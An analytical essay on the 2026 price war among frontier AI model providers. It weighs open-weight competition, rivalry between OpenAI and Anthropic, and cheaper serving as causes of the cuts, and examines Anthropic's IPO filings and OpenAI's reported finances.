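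Over the period in the table, the cost of the example turn fell by 91% on Luna, 73% on Sol, 55% on Fable and 44% on Opus. Most of Fable's fall came from the lower price of cached input. Without it, the turn would have been only 1.4 cents cheaper. *Three Labs Cut Frontier Prices in 72 Hours* (Park, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated savings of about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on long agent tasks for Fable 5.1, which changed only the price of cached input. The article is from a machine-written news site, but the estimates are close to the 27% saving that Artificial Analysis measured and the 44% saving on the example turn.

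The best model on sale nevertheless costs more in December than the best one did in the spring. The price of OpenAI's best model has risen from $2.50 and $15 to $8 and $40, roughly three times as much per token. Anthropic's best generally available model cost $5 and $25 in May. Meanwhile, the capability of a few months earlier became cheap. After the July cut, GPT-5.6 Luna at its highest setting matched GPT-5.4's March score on Artificial Analysis's index at about a thirteenth of the price per token, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*.

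Some price cuts began as temporary offers. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 and planned to raise the price to $3 and $15 in September, but announced on 10 August that it would keep the lower price. OpenAI said its August discount on GPT-5.6 Sol would last three months, but within five weeks it was selling the successor at half the discounted price. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is due to double in price on 1 January, according to Park, and buyers' response will soon show whether a frontier provider can still sustain such an increase.

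### Pressure from open-weight models

If open-weight models caused the cuts, the largest should have been to the cheaper models, soon after strong open-weight releases. The Luna cut fits this well. OpenAI made it two weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and presented it with the chart on which Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the same day, OpenAI cut the price of the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% to $2 and $12, below K3's $3 and $15. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that both companies were releasing cheaper models to keep customers who were switching to Chinese models.

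The timing fits DeepSeek's release less closely. DeepSeek had been selling V4 Flash at $0.14 and $0.28 since April, so OpenAI knew about it when it launched Luna at $1 and $6 in June. OpenAI may have underestimated how many customers would choose DeepSeek anyway. The cut may also have been a response to Google, which had introduced two cheap closed models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, just over a week earlier.

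DeepSeek also raised its prices while OpenAI was lowering them. According to Park, a new version of V4 Pro cost $1.32 and $3.96 in mid-August, up from $0.435 and $0.87. OpenAI still halved Luna's price again in September. DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models could have kept up the pressure, but the V4 Pro increase makes competition from DeepSeek a less likely explanation for OpenAI's cut.

This explanation fits the most capable models much less well. In July K3 came within three points of Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at less than a third of its price per token, and Anthropic kept Fable's input and output prices unchanged for almost four months. Closed models matched Fable 5.1 at a lower price before an open-weight model did. Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as performing at Fable 5.1's level for 40% of the price. After using GPT-6.1 Sol, Woolf judged it comparable to Astra at a fifth of the price.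 Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a month after GPT-6 Sol at the same input and output prices, $2 and $10, which were a third less than Moonshot had charged for K3. This timing suggests that OpenAI's price held down Moonshot's.

### Rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI

If OpenAI and Anthropic were driving each other's prices down, their cuts should come close together, reach similar prices and include models that have no open-weight equal. OpenAI had good reason to undercut Anthropic, which had passed it in number of business customers in April, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI had also missed revenue targets early in the year. On 15 July Sam Altman posted that Sol already cost half as much as Fable 5 and that he would happily deliver it at a quarter, according to *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局* (2026) from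 the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. By late September GPT-6 Sol cost a fifth as much as Fable.

Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all came out within hours of each other on 22 September, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026). Neither company could have built a model in reply that quickly, so the shared date is weak evidence that they were responding to each other. The next week's pricing is stronger evidence. Opus 5.5 had introduced a cached price of 5% of the input price, and seven days later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol with its cached price halved to the same 5%.

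Competition among the top models at first kept prices level but did not lower them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1 at the same $10 and $50 prices, though its cached input cost four times as much. Neither company undercut the other on top models for two months. When Anthropic cut its prices to $8 and $40 in November, OpenAI matched them. Two sellers that follow each other this closely can keep prices high for some time, as long as neither expects to gain more by undercutting the other.

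### Cheaper serving

Both companies said they were passing on lower costs. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power to serve than Opus 5, and OpenAI credited improvements in caching and in running its models. If lower costs fully explain the price cuts, prices should fall roughly in line with costs when a new model or new serving software arrives, and margins should stay the same. The September launches fit this pattern. Fable's cached price also fell far more steeply than its other prices, as one would expect if the provider had improved how it stores and re-reads text.

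The Luna cut does not fit, because OpenAI reduced the price of an unchanged model five weeks after launching it. 华尔街见闻, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had found a closely guarded technique that halved the cost of running its models. At a constant margin, that would have lowered Luna's input price from $1 to $0.50. OpenAI cut it to $0.20, so the further 60% reduction must have come out of its margin, unless costs fell by much more than reported. Woolf also doubts that any company cuts a price by 80% without outside pressure.

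Cost savings also don't explain why the companies passed them on to customers. A provider without competitors could have kept the savings, and OpenAI's spring price increases suggest it would have liked to. Lower costs made large price cuts affordable, and competition led the companies to make them. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Nolan that the price war is reducing the two companies' ability to profit from their models. He thinks investors who expect better models to command ever higher prices misunderstand how technology normally reaches the market.

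Competition from DeepSeek and Google's cheap models is the most convincing explanation for the price cuts on small models. For mid-range models, lower costs and OpenAI's attempt to win back coding customers from Anthropic explain more of the cuts. The November cut at the top of the range came after OpenAI and Anthropic had each spent two months selling cheaper models of their own that were nearly as good.

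### Prices that are not on the list

Many large customers get a discount from the list price by committing to spend millions of dollars a year. *Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a report from The Information in which managers at three software companies said that Anthropic ends the discount when a customer uses up its commitment early. The customer must then negotiate a new agreement or pay more. A seller can only do this if it expects most customers to stay.

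According to *Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI has offered discounts to the coding platform Replit, the online school DataCamp and an American bank, and Replit and Rippling have both shifted work from Anthropic to OpenAI. This work moved from one premium provider to another, at prices that do not appear on public price lists.

Anthropic charges a premium to companies that pay by the token but gives individual subscribers a large discount. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Subscription Value Gap* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis tested the limits of every major plan and found that $200 a month buys about five times as much use from Anthropic as from OpenAI, measured at each company's list prices. The example turn costs twice as much on Opus 5.5 as on GPT-6.1 Sol, so the Anthropic plan covers about two and a half times as many turns. Both companies are trimming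 these discounts. In April, Anthropic had already stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on flat-rate plans, which raised the price for those users.

Providers have also found things they can charge more for. In the week it cut Luna's price, OpenAI was charging $10 and $60 for a faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol, twice the model's normal rate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer their strongest cybersecurity models only to approved customers, and Park notes that OpenAI and Google publish no prices for theirs. Outsiders may therefore be unable to see prices for the models over which providers have most reason to expect pricing power.

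### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and added its third-quarter results a week later. The table shows the first three quarters of 2026. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth over previous quarter | about 130% | 144% | 47% |
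| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | $974m | −$567m |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two items, according to the filing quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. The adjusted margin excludes that charge and stock-based pay. On that basis, profit rose slightly from the second quarter, on much higher sales.

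Price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts together lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to the filing described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, and with the same usage, the adjusted margin would have been nearly 18%, so lower prices could account for up to three of the four points by which it fell. This is an upper limit because some of the usage came from the lower prices. Anthropic attributes the fall largely to short-term computing contracts, which could explain all of it if they cost enough extra. The two effects together may well exceed four points, in which case Anthropic's long-term costs per unit of revenue were still falling.

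Those costs had fallen very quickly before. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. These figures include training as well as serving customers. If computing were nearly the whole cost of serving customers, the margin on serving would have been at least 52% in the second quarter of 2026, though fees to cloud partners could lower it. The 85% margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* must describe something narrower than the whole business, since computing alone took 48% of revenue.

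The third quarter also reflects little of the autumn's price changes. Fable 5.1's lower cached price applied for one month of the quarter and Opus 5.5's prices for nine days. Fable 5.2's prices came later. Anthropic's next results will be the first to cover a full quarter at the new prices.

### OpenAI's reported figures

OpenAI is unlikely to list before 2027. Its figures come from press reports because it has not filed a prospectus. According to 华尔街见闻, it had revenue of $5.7 billion and an operating loss of $9.3 billion in the first quarter. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites an operating margin of about −122% for the same quarter, which would mean a loss of about $7 billion. The two loss figures probably differ because some cost, perhaps stock-based pay, was counted differently.

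By October, OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion reported earlier, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Patience. An annualised $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month, more than twice OpenAI's first-quarter average. Anthropic, which started the year behind OpenAI, averaged $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. Patience warns that the companies count annualised revenue differently.

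The Chinese article compares OpenAI's price cuts with those of Amazon's cloud business, which lowered prices more than 100 times between 2006 and 2018 and still made a profit because its costs were falling faster. It argues that OpenAI is instead using investors' money to cover the gap between its prices and its costs. The $9.3 billion first-quarter loss it cites doesn't show this, because that loss predates the summer's price cuts and includes research and training. OpenAI could have lost that much while charging every customer more than it costs to serve them. Nobody outside the company has published its margin on serving customers, which would settle the question.

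The same article says the two companies might price differently because about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, while more than 60% of OpenAI's comes from consumer subscriptions. It claims that Anthropic's customers would buy the same amount whether prices fell or rose by 75%. Rippling's switch and Anthropic's own discounts are evidence against that claim.

### Customers and commitments

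Two customers provided about a fifth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of the year, or more than $3 billion, Patience reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. Either could test open-weight models, bargain hard or both. The rest of its customer base is broad and growing. At the end of September Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 worth more than $10 million.

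Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. This figure combines customers who left or cut back with those who expanded, so a company that moved its call summaries to DeepSeek and its whole engineering department to Claude Code would still raise it.

Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount. Its customers have made no comparable commitments, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that they can leave at any time.

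These commitments could weaken pricing power later. In 2026 Anthropic was short of capacity and paid extra to serve more requests, so it had little reason to compete for low-value work. If it later has spare capacity in data centres it has already paid for, each extra request will cost almost nothing to serve, and even a very low price will be better than no sale. Open-weight models would then matter more than they do in a shortage, because providers would want the low-value work those models now take.

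### Whether open-weight models slowed Anthropic's growth

The fall in Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth from 144% to 47% exaggerates the slowdown. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, when another 144% increase would have required $28 billion of revenue. The $600 million of price reductions and discounts accounts for about two-fifths of the $1.4 billion difference between the two increases, if the second quarter had no comparable reductions.

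Work lost to open-weight models could account for the remaining $800 million. In Menlo Ventures' survey, open-weight models had 19% of business usage in 2026. If businesses had sent all of it to closed models at average prices, spending on closed models would have been 23% higher, and Anthropic's proportional share of the increase would have been about $4 billion in the third quarter. That is an extreme upper limit, because much of this usage is new demand rather than work taken from closed models, and some of the work had already moved before the summer. But a fifth of that $4 billion would cover the $800 million, so the totals cannot rule out a noticeable effect from open-weight models.

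The more specific evidence points instead to Anthropic's models, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks were weaker in practice than their rivals for part of the year. He notes that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable's data-retention rules put some off, and that Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that AI use dips in the summer, and expects growth to recover in the fourth quarter. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) described OpenAI as the company gaining ground.

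The timing does not point to open-weight models as the cause of the slowdown either. Businesses were already complaining about their AI bills in early June, when the chief executive of the home-appliance company Mill told Axios that the risk of customers switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Use of open-weight models had grown rapidly on the marketplaces that spring, yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the same quarter. Kimi K3's arrival in July coincided with the slowdown, but so did OpenAI's price cuts and Astra.

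Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing at a premium. Some of this probably went to research, but Anthropic would have had less need to pay extra for capacity if customers had been leaving in large numbers. Open-weight models most likely slowed its growth a little, partly by taking work directly and partly by encouraging OpenAI to cut prices and so win customers from Anthropic.

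### The case that frontier providers are gaining

Falling prices can also be read as a sign of success. Woolf reports that on Vercel's gateway, the average price per token had fallen to 43% of its April level by the autumn while total spending kept rising, and he attributes this to models improving faster than they get cheaper. Better models can take on work that nobody gave to AI before, so customers spend more even as each token costs less. Nicolas accepts that any given level of capability becomes about ten times cheaper every year, but thinks this does little harm to companies that keep shifting their premium prices to new models.

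Anthropic's accounts support much of this. Its revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and existing customers spent far more. Investors agreed, at least in November. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The full offering would have raised at most $74 billion at the $70 to $78 a share proposed in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

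Rising revenue does not by itself show pricing power. From the second quarter to the third, Anthropic's sales rose by almost half, but its adjusted profit barely grew. Anthropic also cancelled a planned price increase on Sonnet 5, and OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. These decisions suggest that better models alone do not determine what customers pay.

Pricing power fell in the cheaper tiers and has nearly gone for small models. OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same for these, close to the price of the cheapest open-weight models, and customers can easily replace either company's model. In the middle of the range, the price of the example turn fell by 44% on Opus and 73% on Sol. Anthropic says it cut running costs by 40%, which suggests that much of the fall on Opus came from efficiency. OpenAI cut its price more and gave deep discounts to customers it wanted to win from Anthropic, so its margin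 on Sol has probably shrunk.

The evidence is weakest for the most capable models. Customers paid $10 and $50 for five months, twice the spring price of Anthropic's best generally available model, and the current $8 and $40 is still well above that spring price. Buyers with valuable work clearly accepted the premium. But Fable made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's business customers bought in July, and by late September cheaper models from both companies could do most of what Fable 5.1 and Astra could. If the next Fable keeps its price but cheaper models again close in on it within weeks, the premium will last only as long as Anthropic can keep releasing better models.
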